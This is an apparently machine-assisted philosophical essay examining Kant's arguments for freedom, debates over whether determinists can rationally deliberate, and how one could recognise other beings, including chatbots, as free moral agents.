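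The fault is assuming, without proof, that we have wills. Saunders agrees with Henry Allison that this is not strictly a circle. Kant's argument was about rational beings *with wills*, meaning beings whose reason can move them to act. We clearly have desires and make judgements, but as Reath explains, it does not follow that our judgements control what we do. The dealer's deliberation might have no effect on which desire she acts on, so that she would have acted on the same one without deliberating.

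Kant tries to resolve the problem by asking whether we take a different standpoint when we think of ourselves as free causes than when we look at our actions as events (4:450). He first distinguishes ideas that come to us without our choosing, as in seeing and hearing, from those we produce ourselves. The unchosen ones, including what we learn by introspection, show us only appearances. But we also find in ourselves a purely active capacity, reason (4:452). Kant ranks it above the understanding, which can only organise what the senses supply. Reason forms ideas that go beyond anything the senses could give us, such as the idea that led to the third antinomy, of a complete series of causes.

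Kant argues that a being with this capacity can consider itself from two standpoints. As part of the world of the senses, it is subject to the laws of nature. As an intelligence, it belongs to an intelligible world, whose laws come from reason alone, and from that standpoint it can think of its own will only as free (4:452). Kant concludes that he has removed the suspicion of a circle, because his reason for thinking that we are free does not come from morality (4:453).

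Kant also uses the two standpoints to explain why morality takes the form of commands. The dealer would always act morally if she belonged only to the intelligible world, and would always follow her desires if she belonged only to the world of the senses. Because she belongs to both, and the intelligible world is the ground of the world of the senses, she experiences the law of the intelligible world as something she *ought* to obey (4:453–454).

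This argument avoids the circle because it starts from our ability to think, but it does not show that we have wills. In Reath's sympathetic reconstruction, theoretical reason sets itself the goal of a complete and systematic body of knowledge, and draws the rules for its inquiries from that goal. Since we have one capacity that governs itself in this way, we have some reason to suppose that our capacity to desire and act can do so too. Reath calls the argument "inconclusive", and a more favourable verdict is hard to justify. He cites Dieter Henrich's objection that we cannot infer a free will from a free judgement. An astronomer, for example, might reason flawlessly about eclipses and still be unable to resist her strongest desire.

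As Mieth and Rosenthal note, the argument about judgement did not mention things in themselves, so a reader who does not believe in them could accept it. But Kant's appeal to two standpoints reintroduces them, along with the old difficulty of how a cause outside time could make a difference to anything. Mieth and Rosenthal quote a dilemma from Lewis White Beck: if this kind of freedom makes a difference to the uniformity of nature, then nature is not uniform, and if it makes none, calling it freedom is "a vain pretension".

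Saunders has the best reply to the complaint that Kant only assumes we have wills. He argues that what Kant calls a deduction is meant to secure our right to something we already take ourselves to have, and that we need one only where there are reasonable grounds for doubt. A landowner, for example, has to prove her title if someone produces a rival deed, but not to every passer-by. On this view, since we all take ourselves to have wills, Kant has to answer particular reasons for doubt, such as the worry that natural causes leave no room for freedom, but he doesn't have to convince someone who starts with no opinion. This makes his task more manageable, but the result is only a right to go on thinking of ourselves as free, which doesn't show that we are.

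### The fact of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant says that our knowledge cannot begin with freedom, because we are not immediately conscious of it and cannot infer it from experience (5:29). Instead, we are immediately conscious of the moral law as soon as we form maxims.

Kant gives the example of a man whose maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means (5:27). The man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. He asks whether everyone could follow a law permitting people to deny having received a deposit when nobody can prove it. He sees at once that such a law would destroy itself, because nobody would make deposits any more. Kant thinks the man needs no special knowledge to see this, and that he also sees that his greed does not exempt him.

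Kant calls our consciousness of the moral law a "fact of reason" (5:31). He means that it forces itself on us even though we cannot derive it from anything we knew before, including our freedom. He does not mean that anyone has observed it. As evidence that everyone is aware of the moral law, he points to how people judge themselves. A man who has lost at cards may be annoyed at his own foolishness, but one who knows that he won by cheating must despise himself, despite the money he gained (5:37).

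Freedom then follows from the moral law. The law requires us to act on a maxim because of its form, that is, because it could be a law for everyone. Only reason can grasp that form, not the senses, so Kant concludes that it is not one of the natural causes of events. A will that can act on it must therefore be able to act independently of natural causes, which is transcendental freedom (5:28–29). Kant says in a footnote that freedom is the reason there is a moral law in us, and that the moral law is how we know we are free (5:4).

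The calculator example is a problem for this argument too. A calculator can add seven to five even though numbers, like the form of a law, are not events in nature. The dealer's *thought* that not everyone could lie as she is tempted to is an event in time. It might have natural causes and might in turn cause her to tell the truth. To rule this out, Kant needs the further claim that she could act on the law whatever her past had made her think and want. He bases this claim on the idea that she can do what she ought to do, which he illustrates with the example of a man threatened with the gallows.

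### The gallows

Kant asks us to imagine a man who says that he cannot resist his lust when he has the opportunity to satisfy it (5:30). If the man knew he would be hanged immediately afterwards, Kant has little doubt that he could control himself. Kant then supposes that the man's ruler threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man whom the ruler wants to destroy. The man might not dare to say that he *would* overcome his love of life and refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit without hesitation that he *could*. He judges that "he can do a certain thing because he is conscious that he ought", and so recognises a freedom that he would never have known about without the moral law.

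The man's self-control outside the house proves very little. He gives up one desire because he has a stronger one, to stay alive, and an animal might do the same. When the ruler threatens him, his strongest desire favors lying. If he still thinks he could tell the truth, Kant thinks the only basis for his belief is his awareness that he ought to. He hasn't found a stronger desire in himself, and he need not ever have done anything so brave.

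Kant's evidence in this example is the man's judgement that he could refuse, not what he would actually do, so the argument is only as strong as that judgement. If a real ruler made this threat to a hundred people and thirty refused to lie, an observer could put their refusals down to pride, pity, or the hope of heaven. The seventy lies would not show that those people could not have refused. Kant says only that experience confirms the order in which we arrive at these ideas, with the moral law first and freedom second.

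### Whether "ought" implies "can"

"Ought implies can" seems false as a general rule, since someone who has gambled away borrowed money ought to repay it even if he can't. Kant's version is narrower. He says that everyone can always satisfy the demands of morality because they concern only our maxims, whereas making ourselves happy also depends on our strength and circumstances (5:36–37). The gambler can sincerely resolve to repay the money and do whatever he can, even if he is unable to find it. Likewise, the man under threat can refuse to help destroy the honourable man, even if he is unable to save that man's life.

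This answers the case of the gambler, but the principle now concerns the very power in dispute. Kant says that in moral matters a person can do whatever he wants to do (5:37). A determinist can agree that the man would refuse to lie if he wanted to badly enough, but still ask whether, given his upbringing and his fear of death, he could have wanted to. If "can" means only that he would refuse if he chose to, his duty implies no more freedom than a compatibilist already accepts. Kant needs the man to be able to refuse even with his past exactly as it was.

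Someone could also argue from a lack of freedom to a lack of duty. If "ought" implies "can", then a man who cannot refuse has no duty to refuse, so strong evidence that fear had made refusal impossible would be evidence against the duty. Kant's best reply is that no one could have such evidence. On his view, theoretical reason can neither prove nor disprove freedom, so it leaves a "vacant place", which the moral law then fills (5:49). Since we are certain of the law and have no proof against freedom, we should reason from the law to freedom and not the other way. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts things in themselves, but a determinist who thinks that events in time are all there is will deny that theoretical reason leaves freedom possible.

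One can also question Kant's starting point, because someone might feel bound by a law without being bound by it, perhaps because of a strict upbringing. Korsgaard reports a familiar view that Kant fell back on a dogmatic appeal to intuition when he could not find a satisfactory proof of the moral law. According to Karl Ameriks, Kant acknowledged at the end of his career that his practical philosophy was "dogmatic". Korsgaard replies that, for Kant, we work out what the moral law says by asking what could bind every rational being unconditionally, as in the *Groundwork*, rather than by hearing a voice in our heads. That is a fair defence of how we know what the law says, but she agrees that Kant still had to explain why it has authority over us.

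### Whether Kant reversed his argument

Many readers think Kant reversed his argument between 1785 and 1788. Ameriks holds that Kant had to "recast his treatment of freedom radically" because, when he revised the *Critique of Pure Reason* in 1787, he put stricter limits on what we can know about ourselves. If we cannot learn what we are in ourselves from the fact that we think, the way out of the circle fails. *The Deductions of Freedom/Morality-as-Autonomy* (2016) also argues that Kant radically changed his mind.

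Others think that the *Groundwork* argument was moral all along. Saunders lists Jens Timmermann and Henrich among them, although he also cites Henrich for the view that Kant was still attempting a theoretical proof in 1785. Ware (2017) argues in *Kant's deductions of morality and freedom* that the intelligible world of the *Groundwork* is already a moral idea and plays much the same role as the later fact of reason.

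There is some good evidence for this. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant announces that he will derive the concept of freedom "from pure practical reason" (4:447). He also claims that even the worst scoundrel, when shown examples of honesty and kindness, wishes to be like that, and in wishing this thinks of himself as free from his desires (4:454). That is close to the argument of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). One can also doubt whether Kant learned anything between 1785 and 1788 that he could not have known at the start, though Ameriks points to the 1787 revision of the *Critique of Pure Reason*.

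The evidence for a change of mind still seems stronger. If Kant had meant to start from morality in 1785, it would be strange for him to worry that he had assumed freedom only for the sake of the moral law, and stranger to answer that worry by pointing to reason's ability to form ideas. He also refers at the end of the *Groundwork* to "our deduction of the supreme principle of morality" (4:463), but says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that such a deduction has been "vainly sought" (5:47). *From Deduction to Deed* (2008) likewise concludes that the later book gives up the earlier attempt. But "reversal" overstates the change, because in both books freedom and the moral law imply each other, and Kant changed his view only of which we can know first.

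Korsgaard thinks the later argument is closer to the truth but that we need parts of both. She thinks Kant was wrong to suppose that only morality raises a puzzle about how reason can move us. He saw no puzzle about taking the means to our ends because he thought desire supplies the motive. But the principle that we should take the means to our ends also binds every rational being, whatever her ends, and wanting something does not by itself make anyone follow it. Someone who doubts that reason could lead the dealer to be honest should therefore also doubt that it could lead her to place an advertisement because she wants to sell a car. For Korsgaard, both this principle and the moral one are part of what it is to act at all, rather than being driven by one's desires.

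Korsgaard grants that we can doubt whether we are active in this sense. She answers that a person who has to act must think of herself as free, and so as bound by both principles. If the person can act on them, Korsgaard argues, she really is free. The dealer cannot settle what to say to the buyer by wondering whether she is capable of deciding. Someone watching her does not have to decide what she will say, so he can accept this argument and still doubt that she can act on either principle.

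## Whether having to presuppose freedom is a reason to believe in it

If Kant is right, the dealer has to think of herself as free while she decides what to tell the buyer. This might show that she really is free, or only that she is entitled to believe it, because she cannot do without the belief and nobody can refute it. Or it might show only that she can't help thinking so, in which case the thought would be no more evidence that she is free than a fear of heights is evidence that a balcony is weak.

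Van Inwagen (2009) argues in *The Powers of Rational Beings* that our belief in free will is no evidence that we have it. He claims that nobody could try to decide anything without this belief, and that a person who never tried to decide anything would probably starve in the wild. If so, evolution would have given us the belief whether it was true or false. He thinks that our holding it is not even evidence that the idea of free will is consistent. He still believes in free will, because he cannot give the belief up and finds it wholly implausible that it is an illusion, but he does not present this as a proof.

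### Freedom from the practical standpoint

Korsgaard avoids the problem by denying that the presupposition has to be a belief about the world. From the theoretical standpoint, a person explains and predicts events, and from the practical standpoint she decides what to do. Korsgaard takes freedom to be a condition of deciding, not a theory about what causes what. Thomas Hill, another American philosopher, reads Kant in much the same way. Korsgaard says in *Morality as freedom* that a person must choose as if she were free. In a passage that Dickey's *Act with the Presupposition of Being Free* quotes at the head of a poem, she adds that this is "quite consistent with believing yourself to be fully determined".

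On this reading, Kant doesn't need a second world in which the dealer's freedom operates, but he may be left with too weak an account of freedom. Saunders (2015), in *Reason, Freedom and Morality*, defends the *Groundwork* argument but rejects any account of freedom that leaves out metaphysics. One reason to reject such accounts is that if the buyer blames the dealer for lying, he supposes that she could have told the truth, not merely that she had to think she could.

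Dana Nelkin raises a different objection in "Two Standpoints and the Belief in Freedom" (2000). A person who takes up both standpoints still seems to hold two conflicting beliefs. Suppose the dealer reads physics in the evenings and becomes convinced that determinism is true and rules out freedom. When a buyer asks about the gearbox the next morning, she thinks of herself as free. But people keep their beliefs when they change activities, just as an accountant who dines with a bankrupt client still believes the client is bankrupt. So if the dealer believes on the lot that she is free and believes at home that she is not, she holds contradictory beliefs in both places.

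Korsgaard can answer that a person can choose as if she were free without believing that she is, just as a juror can presume innocence while privately thinking the defendant guilty. This answer works, but then the dealer's presupposition gives her no more reason to believe in her freedom than the juror's presumption gives him to believe in the defendant's innocence. It is also hard to keep belief out of the account. Korsgaard (2012), in *Introduction to the Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, writes that people who act rationally "think that [they] could have chosen otherwise", and thinking that something is so looks very much like believing it. Whether the dealer contradicts herself therefore depends on what a person has to believe in order to deliberate.

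### Van Inwagen's locked doors

Van Inwagen thinks that a deliberator must believe she can do each of the acts she is considering. In his example, you are in a room with one door, deciding whether to leave, when you hear a click that may have been the lock. You no longer believe that you can leave, though you don't believe that you can't. He thinks you must therefore stop trying to decide whether to leave. You can still decide something else, such as whether to try the handle or whether to leave if the door turns out to be unlocked.

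In an earlier version from 1983, which Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, quotes, the room has two doors. The man inside believes that one is locked and the other is not, and has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen invites us to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by, and expects us to fail. The case matters because a determinist seems to be in the same position whenever she has a decision to make. The argument runs as follows:

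1. Anyone who deliberates between two acts believes that she is able to do either.
2. If determinism is true, nobody is ever able to do anything except what she actually does.
3. Therefore anyone who accepts determinism and its consequences, and still deliberates, has inconsistent beliefs.

A compatibilist will reject the second premise, because she thinks determinism is compatible with the ability to do otherwise. If we grant the premise, the conclusion is that anyone who denies free will contradicts themselves every time they make up their mind. They could restore consistency by giving up either belief, and the argument does not show which is false. Van Inwagen could add that nobody can give up deliberating, so they must give up the denial of free will. That would be practical advice about which belief to drop, but it would not be evidence about whether the dealer is free.

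### What a deliberator needs to believe

The first premise is also open to doubt. In *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, Kapitan (1986) proposes that a person takes an act to be open to her when she presumes that she would do it if, and only if, she chose to, and that no set of her beliefs implies either that she will do it or that she won't.

Kapitan shows with two examples that both conditions are necessary. In the first, Nadia is in an ice cream shop and knows that she would eat chocolate if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, it gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't deliberate about chocolate, even though her choice would be effective. In the second, a man is in a room whose only door will either fly open at eleven o'clock or stay locked. His beliefs don't settle which will happen, but he cannot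 deliberate about whether to open the door at eleven because his choice would make no difference.

The same condition explains van Inwagen's cases without referring to free will. The man with two doors does not believe that he would get out by the left door if he chose it, since it might be the locked one. Pereboom, whose version Caruso adopts, gives a similar explanation. On his account, a deliberator must not be certain which act she will perform, and must not think that any option conflicts with what she regards as settled. She must also believe that if she judged one of the acts best, she would normally do it because of that judgement. Pereboom denies that we have the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame, so he needs an account on which he can deliberate without contradicting himself.

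On this account, the dealer can be a determinist and still decide rationally what to say. She believes that the past and the laws of nature have already fixed her answer, but she doesn't know what it is. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that deciders cannot in general predict their own decisions. She also believes that she will mention the gearbox if she concludes that she should, and that she will keep quiet if she concludes that she should do that instead. Both conditionals can be true in a deterministic world, although she will reach only one of the conclusions. Similarly, it can be true that a car that stood on the lot all day would have started if someone had turned the key.

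Someone might object that the dealer still believes one of her options is impossible, since she thinks earlier events have ruled it out. Kapitan replies that she believes only that earlier events have settled what she will do, whatever that is. She does not believe of either honesty or lying in particular that it has been ruled out. Likewise, a guest at an awards ceremony believes that the envelope on the stage names the winner, without believing of any particular nominee that she has lost. Kapitan admits that this reply does not fully resolve the problem, because the dealer would still contradict herself if deliberating required her to believe of each option that nothing had yet settled whether she would choose it.

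To test whether deliberation does require this, he returns to Nadia, who still has 32 flavours to choose from. An astrologer has convinced her that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain flavour, but has not told her which. If deliberation required her to think that nothing had settled any of her options, she could not rationally choose a flavour and would have to go without ice cream. That seems absurd, since she is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get the flavour she chooses. Kapitan concedes that intuitions clash here and that psychologists might have to settle the matter, but the example makes van Inwagen's first premise look too strong. Nadia believes that her choice will be effective, which is the belief the man with two doors lacks.

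Cohen, in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, argues that these conditions are too weak. In his example, Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to give it to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. They will not change her judgement about which is best, but they will make her slightly more or less selfish while she deliberates, enough to make her press the button they picked. Cohen argues that Betty meets Pereboom's conditions, and Kapitan's too, yet cannot rationally deliberate about which button to press. He then replaces the manipulation with programming at the start of her life, then with her community's training practices, and finally with ordinary determinism. Since he finds no relevant difference between any two neighbouring cases, he concludes that a determinist cannot rationally deliberate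 either.

Caruso replies that Betty can deliberate, because the causes of her action pass through her own decision. He contrasts her with someone watching billiards on television, whose decisions have no effect on which ball goes in. But he seems to concede too much to the neuroscientists. If the coin was fair, Betty should think that she has a 50 per cent chance of pressing the left button, whichever button she judges best. She knows that her judgement makes no difference, so it is hard to see what she would gain by forming one. She meets Pereboom's condition only because it concerns what she would do under *normal* conditions, and she knows that hers are not normal.

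A better reply is to strengthen the condition by requiring a deliberator to believe that her conclusion will affect how likely she is to do each thing in her actual situation. A smoker deciding whether to quit can meet this condition even if he expects his resolve to weaken, as long as he thinks that resolving to quit improves his chances. Betty does not meet it, but an ordinary determinist does, and in Cohen's last case Betty's own reasoning determines which button she presses. *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) likewise objects that Pereboom cannot explain why it is irrational to deliberate in one situation and rational in another that he accepts. The strengthened condition provides at least part of that explanation.

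All of this applies to nonhuman deliberators too. Cohen describes Daniel Dennett's example of a deterministic robot, the "Mark 1 Deterministic Deliberator", which has a real opportunity whenever the outcome of its deliberation will be a decisive factor in what happens. An incompatibilist could accept that the robot deliberates and still deny that it is free.

### Whether freedom is an unavoidable illusion

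If van Inwagen is right about what deliberators believe, and determinism is true and rules out freedom, then everyone who has ever made a decision has believed something false. In a passage that Kapitan quotes, the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda says that we would then be "condemned to presuppose a falsehood" and that the universe would be ugly.

Van Inwagen uses a drawing of a road to show how such an illusion might arise. From across the room, the road seems to split into four branches, but a viewer who comes closer sees that small gaps separate three of them from the road. A determinist thinks that all our alternatives are like those three branches, and that we would see the gaps if we knew enough about what causes our actions.

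Kant compared the illusions of metaphysics, which persist even after we understand them, to the moon looking larger when it rises. An astronomer still sees it that way, although he is not deceived (A297/B354). Kant was not writing about freedom in particular, but the comparison fits our sense of freedom fairly well. Nelkin, as quoted on the website Information Philosopher, calls that sense "unshakeable" and adds that philosophical arguments and experimental results can easily make us question its accuracy.

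But the comparison fails in two ways. First, the astronomer no longer believes that the rising moon is larger. If freedom were like that, the dealer could stop believing she was free and go on making decisions, even though she still seemed free to herself. Van Inwagen says she cannot do this. Second, the astronomer can show that the appearance is false by measuring the moon when it is low and again when it is high. Kant thought that nobody could measure freedom in this way. If he is right, no one can show that our sense of freedom is an illusion, though the same is true of many things nobody has any reason to believe.

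Kapitan gives a better answer to the charge of illusion. When a hiker at a fork in the path says that, as far as he can tell, he could take either branch, he is right. Nothing he believes settles which way he will go, and he can tell this from his own experience. He makes a mistake only if he claims that nothing at all has settled it, because he does not experience all the past and present causes that might affect his choice. So the feeling of freedom need not be an illusion even if determinism is true, although a theory based on that feeling may be false.

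*Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that an account of this kind can explain why we seem free if we are not, or serve as a compatibilist account of what our freedom is if we are. On Kapitan's account, the dealer's options would seem open to her whether or not she had transcendental freedom, so their seeming open is not evidence that she has it.

### Kant's reply

Kant knew the objection that needing something to be true does not make it true. Thomas Wizenmann, a contemporary, had illustrated it with a man who falls in love with an idea of beauty that exists only in his head and concludes that its object must really exist somewhere. In a footnote to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant agrees that nobody can argue this way from a need that comes from desire (5:143). But he claims that a need of reason is different, because it comes from the moral law, which binds everyone regardless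 of what they want. If the law commands something that theoretical reason cannot show to be impossible, he thinks we may assume whatever has to be true for us to obey.

This is a reasonable defence of the second conclusion, that we are entitled to believe in freedom, but it relies on the moral law rather than on deliberation. Nadia doesn't need freedom from natural causes to deliberate between flavours. If the dealer's deliberation involves a stronger presupposition, that must be because she recognises that she *ought* to tell the truth, whatever her past has made her want. The defence therefore does not support the *Groundwork* argument, which tried to derive the moral law from the idea of freedom that every deliberator shares. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* raises a related objection to Korsgaard's version. It argues that her premise that we must choose as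 if we were free shows at most that we always do act on maxims we can will as universal laws, not that we should.

*Kant's Demonstration of Free Will, Or, How to Do Things with Concepts* (2016) offers Kant another reply. It argues that his proof of freedom is practical, and that a practical proof works by bringing its object into existence. Someone who doubts that he can make a promise can settle the question by making one. The dealer might similarly demonstrate her freedom by acting on the moral law. But a promise is a promise whatever caused the speaker to make it, whereas an act is free in Kant's sense only if nothing earlier determined it. The dealer can make it true that she was honest by telling the truth, but not that her honesty wasn't determined by her upbringing.

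The remaining claim is that, when deciding, the dealer has to treat both answers as open as far as she knows, and to treat her reasoning as affecting which one she gives. She has to do this whatever anyone discovers about the causes of her conduct, and she can do it consistently even if she is a determinist. If she also accepts that she ought to tell the truth, whatever the consequences for her, Kant can offer her a reason to believe that she is free in his stronger sense, provided that nobody can show she is not. He cannot offer her that reason when she is only deciding where to advertise the car.

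## How one could know that another being is free

Kant's reason for believing in freedom works only in the first person. The dealer is aware that she ought to tell the truth and concludes that she can. The buyer has no access to her awareness, but he will thank her for honesty or blame her for a lie, and for Kant only a free being can deserve either. If he then talks to the rival dealership's chatbot, he needs some way to tell whether it is free too.

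### Saunders's problem of recognition

Saunders (2016), in *Kant and the Problem of Recognition*, argues that Kant gives the buyer no way to do this:

1. A person learns that she is free only through her own consciousness of duty.
2. Nobody else shares that consciousness.
3. Natural causes determine everything that anyone can observe about her, so observing her cannot show that she is free.
4. Therefore nobody can know which other beings are free.

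Saunders thinks we obviously recognise each other as rational agents, and he concludes that something must be wrong with transcendental idealism, Kant's doctrine that we know things only as they appear to us. He grants that the doctrine makes freedom possible.

He asks us to imagine a scientist who can predict everything that happens in nature. The scientist goes to a supermarket for food, where he could eat the vegetables, the animal products, any living animals, or the other shoppers. He can predict all of these equally well. The causes of the shoppers' behaviour are mostly inside them, but Kant said that inner causes alone give a thing only the freedom of a turnspit. For Kant, much of the reason not to eat the shoppers is that they are rational agents, but the scientist can't learn this from his complete knowledge of nature.

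More observation would not help, because the scientist already knows everything he could observe. *Fichte's Practical Response to the Problem of Other Minds* argues that Kant's position is even worse, because in Kant's view the scientist cannot have theoretical knowledge even of his own freedom. He therefore has no established case of freedom to compare the shoppers with.

### Conduct, analogy and the practical standpoint

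Kant would probably begin with a person's empirical character, which he takes as a sign of her intelligible character. The buyer can estimate what principles the dealer acts on from the pattern in her conduct (A549/B577). Saunders replies that a crude cyborg's behaviour also follows rules. Anyone can tell that the person is a rational agent and the cyborg isn't, but he thinks Kant cannot justify even this easy judgement.

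He slightly overstates the point, because Kant can observe as well as anyone that a person follows arguments and changes her plans when someone shows her a mistake, while a crude cyborg does neither. But Kant cannot show that this difference has anything to do with transcendental freedom. People treat smoke as a sign of fire because they have seen fires produce smoke. Nobody has observed an intelligible character, so nobody could have learned which patterns of conduct go with one.

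The scientist might instead reason by analogy that because he is human and free, other humans are probably free too. Saunders calls this a poor argument because it generalises from a single case. One case can be enough, though, if we understand it. Someone who takes a watch apart and sees how the spring drives the hands can reasonably expect other watches of the same design to contain springs. But Kant denies that we can understand how a ground outside time produces conduct, so the scientist doesn't know which of his own features go with his freedom. The buyer likewise can't tell from his own case which similarities matter. He has a human body like the dealer, and he can talk about gearboxes like both the dealer and the chatbot.

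A better analogy would start from behaviour. The scientist knows from the moral law that he is free, notices certain patterns in his own conduct, and infers that other beings with those patterns are free too. Saunders finds this promising but thinks Kant cannot use it. When the scientist observes his own conduct, he sees only events with natural causes, so he has no more reason to link a pattern to freedom in his own case than in anyone else's.

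Korsgaard's distinction between standpoints suggests that the scientist should ask his question from the practical standpoint, not as a predictor. Saunders answers that before the scientist can treat the shoppers differently from the vegetables, he must make a theoretical judgement about what kind of thing each of them is. A defender of Kant could add a rule of caution, that we should treat anything that might be free as if it were. But no observation could rule out that a carrot has a free ground outside time, so the rule would forbid the scientist to eat even vegetables.

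Saunders directed much of his argument against the Kant scholar Jeanine Grenberg, who holds that we discover our freedom by reflecting on our own experience of obligation. In *A Defense of First-Personal Phenomenological Experience*, Grenberg (2018) replies that even in our own case we experience obligation rather than freedom, and infer with confidence, though not certainty, that we are free to do what we ought. She suggests that someone who knows the conflict between happiness and duty from the inside may be able to see it in another person, and likewise become confident that that person is free too. Grenberg admits that this account is unfinished, since nobody can feel another person's conflict.

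Her suggestion is the most useful of these replies. If the buyer sees the dealer hesitate, glance at the price and then mention the gearbox, he has some evidence that she felt she ought to. We have the same kind of evidence that other people are in pain, so a Kantian who relies on it faces only the usual problem of other minds. The buyer can then reason from her duty to her freedom, just as she does. But his inference has the same weaknesses as hers, since both depend on "ought implies can" in Kant's strong sense. He also has to judge whether she is really bound by a duty or only behaves as if she felt bound by one, since even a chatbot can describe a conflict between honesty and profit very well.

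### Agency as a part of nature

Saunders proposes to give up the view that nature contains only mechanism, because on that view freedom has to be somewhere nobody can see it. Kant recognised in the *Critique of Judgement* that we explain living things by their ends. For example, we say that a dog drinks on a hot day because it has been running about and is thirsty. Kant claimed only that we have to think about organisms this way. Saunders follows later German philosophers, especially Schelling and Hegel, in thinking that organisms really are a different kind of thing.

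A dog isn't free just because its ends explain its behaviour. Saunders adds that some organisms, once they have language and a culture, can reflect on whether their ends are worth pursuing. He borrows the philosopher John McDowell's idea of "second nature", the capacity to respond to reasons, which human beings acquire through their upbringing. This capacity is as natural as digestion, and Saunders thinks we can see it at work.

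Saunders borrows Grenberg's example of a child who chases seagulls along a beach and feels that she is making them fly away. Grenberg uses it to describe how activity feels to the child, but Saunders points out that someone watching from the promenade can also see that she is discovering what she can do, just as psychologists observe toddlers enjoying the effect of their fingers on mud. An observer may be mistaken in a particular case, but Saunders thinks we can often be sure enough to count as knowing. The scientist in the supermarket can then use biology and psychology, as well as physics, to distinguish the shoppers from the vegetables.

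A Kantian who accepts this gives up freedom's protection from science, because if freedom is part of nature, evidence can count against it as well as for it. In *Timeless Freedom in Kant* (2022), Saunders describes three options for a Kantian: defend the claim that freedom is outside time, drop that claim but try to keep transcendental idealism, or give up both. His solution to the problem of recognition takes the third option.

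It is also doubtful that Saunders's solution gives us the freedom he wants. He agrees with Kant that a compatibilist's freedom is not enough. But a dog's drinking can be both purposeful and determined by physical causes, and the same may be true of a person's reflection on her ends. The onlooker on the beach sees a child acting for a purpose, which a compatibilist can accept without changing her view. To know that the child is free in the sense Saunders wants, the onlooker would have to see that nothing earlier determined the child's action, which Kant said nobody could observe.

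### Recognition as something people do

All of these proposals treat recognition as a way of finding something out. Johann Gottlieb Fichte (1762–1814), who took Kant's philosophy in a new direction, thought that people become aware of their own freedom only because others have already treated them as free. His argument in *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796–97) starts from a puzzle about self-consciousness. To be conscious of herself as a free agent, a person must find herself acting on some object. To act on the object, she must already have perceived it, and Fichte held that she could perceive it only if she was already conscious of herself as active. Each moment of self-consciousness therefore seems to require an earlier one, and it is hard to see how the first could occur.

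Fichte's solution is that the first object must itself be a summons, his term for a call to act. A person who understands the summons grasps that someone expects her to act freely, and so becomes aware that she can. Even if she ignores it, she has made a choice. Fichte argues that only a rational being could issue a summons, because the summoner must have the idea of freedom and expect to be understood. He says we ordinarily call this process upbringing.

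The buyer does something similar when he asks the dealer about the gearbox. He leaves the answer up to her, rather than shaking or drugging her to get the truth. Treating her this way is part of recognising her as free. Fichte thinks this recognition must also be mutual, since neither of them can expect to be treated as free by someone they treat as a thing.

If Fichte's argument works, every free being has met at least one other, so the scientist can be sure that he is not the only one. But the argument doesn't help him pick out the others. A customer who reads "Which car would you like to see?" on a screen becomes aware that he has a choice, whether or not anything behind the screen has an idea of freedom. Fichte could say that the summons ultimately comes from the people whose writing the chatbot learned from. *Behaviourism's Revenge* notes, following Schwitzgebel and Pober, that the sophisticated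 behaviour of language models derives from our own. But then the question on the screen is evidence about those people, and the customer still doesn't know whether the chatbot is free.

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson also started from how people treat each other. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he argued that holding someone responsible consists largely in being ready to feel what he called reactive attitudes towards her, such as resentment and gratitude. We feel these attitudes in response to the good or ill will people show us. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent him only if he did it out of contempt.

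Strawson distinguished two ways in which we give up resentment. Sometimes we learn that a person didn't know what she was doing, or that someone pushed her, but we still regard her as responsible in general. In other cases, as with a small child or someone with severe delusions, we take what he called the objective attitude and ask how to manage, treat or train the person. He thought that determinism, if true, would give us no reason to take this attitude towards everyone, since we never excuse people because determinism is true. He also doubted that people could live with each other without any reactive attitudes, such as resentment.

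Behdadi and Munthe propose a similar change of question for machines. They argue that the debate about what moral agency requires has become too confused to help anyone decide what to do about actual systems. They would instead ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency. For example, if the chatbot lied about the gearbox and the buyer had an accident, should anyone blame the chatbot, make its owner pay, or divide the responsibility among its designers, investors and users?

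Behdadi and Munthe mention several suggestions for how machines might be included in practices of moral responsibility. Sven Nyholm proposes that people and machines who work together could share agency and responsibility, and John Sullins compares machines to dogs that people breed and train for a task. For very advanced systems, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison may be with children, whom we hold responsible for more as they grow up. How far to include a machine would depend on how valuable its task is, what harm it might do, and how including it would affect people's relations with each other.

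This approach suits some decisions. A court can order the dealership to pay for the accident without knowing whether its chatbot is free. But many people think blame is justified only if the wrongdoer deserves it, which depends on what she is like and what she did. If the chatbot were a responsible moral agent, its owner could not remove its guilt by accepting the blame. Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge this and say that setting desert aside requires an ethical argument.

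Behdadi and Munthe also raise what they call a demarcation problem. There may be no test that admits every human being who belongs in these practices and excludes every machine that doesn't. A rule that responsible agents must be able to explain their reasons, for instance, would exclude some people who have difficulty speaking but admit a fluent chatbot. Behdadi and Munthe are not sure how serious the problem is.

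### Whether such practices can be mistaken

People often make mistakes about whom to resent, and ordinary evidence corrects them. A buyer who resents a dealer for saying nothing about the gearbox may learn that the mechanic's report never reached her, so she bore him no ill will. Or he may learn that she had a high fever and didn't understand his question, so she couldn't have responded to a demand for honesty at that moment. Similarly, a caller who has thanked a patient voice on the telephone will feel silly on learning that it was a recording, which would have said the same thing whatever he did.

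Whether a whole society could be mistaken is more controversial. Torrance (2014) contrasts two views of the status of machines, using the example of a household's robot gardener. A realist thinks there is a fact about whether the robot is conscious and what moral status it has, whatever people think of it. A social-relationist thinks these matters depend on the relations between the robot and the people around it. If only prevailing relations counted, a society could not be wrong about who belongs in its moral practices. But slaveholders were wrong about the people they treated as property, and had plenty of evidence of their mistake, since those people reasoned, made plans and objected to their treatment. Social relations may affect what we owe each other, but they cannot be the only thing that makes someone a moral agent.

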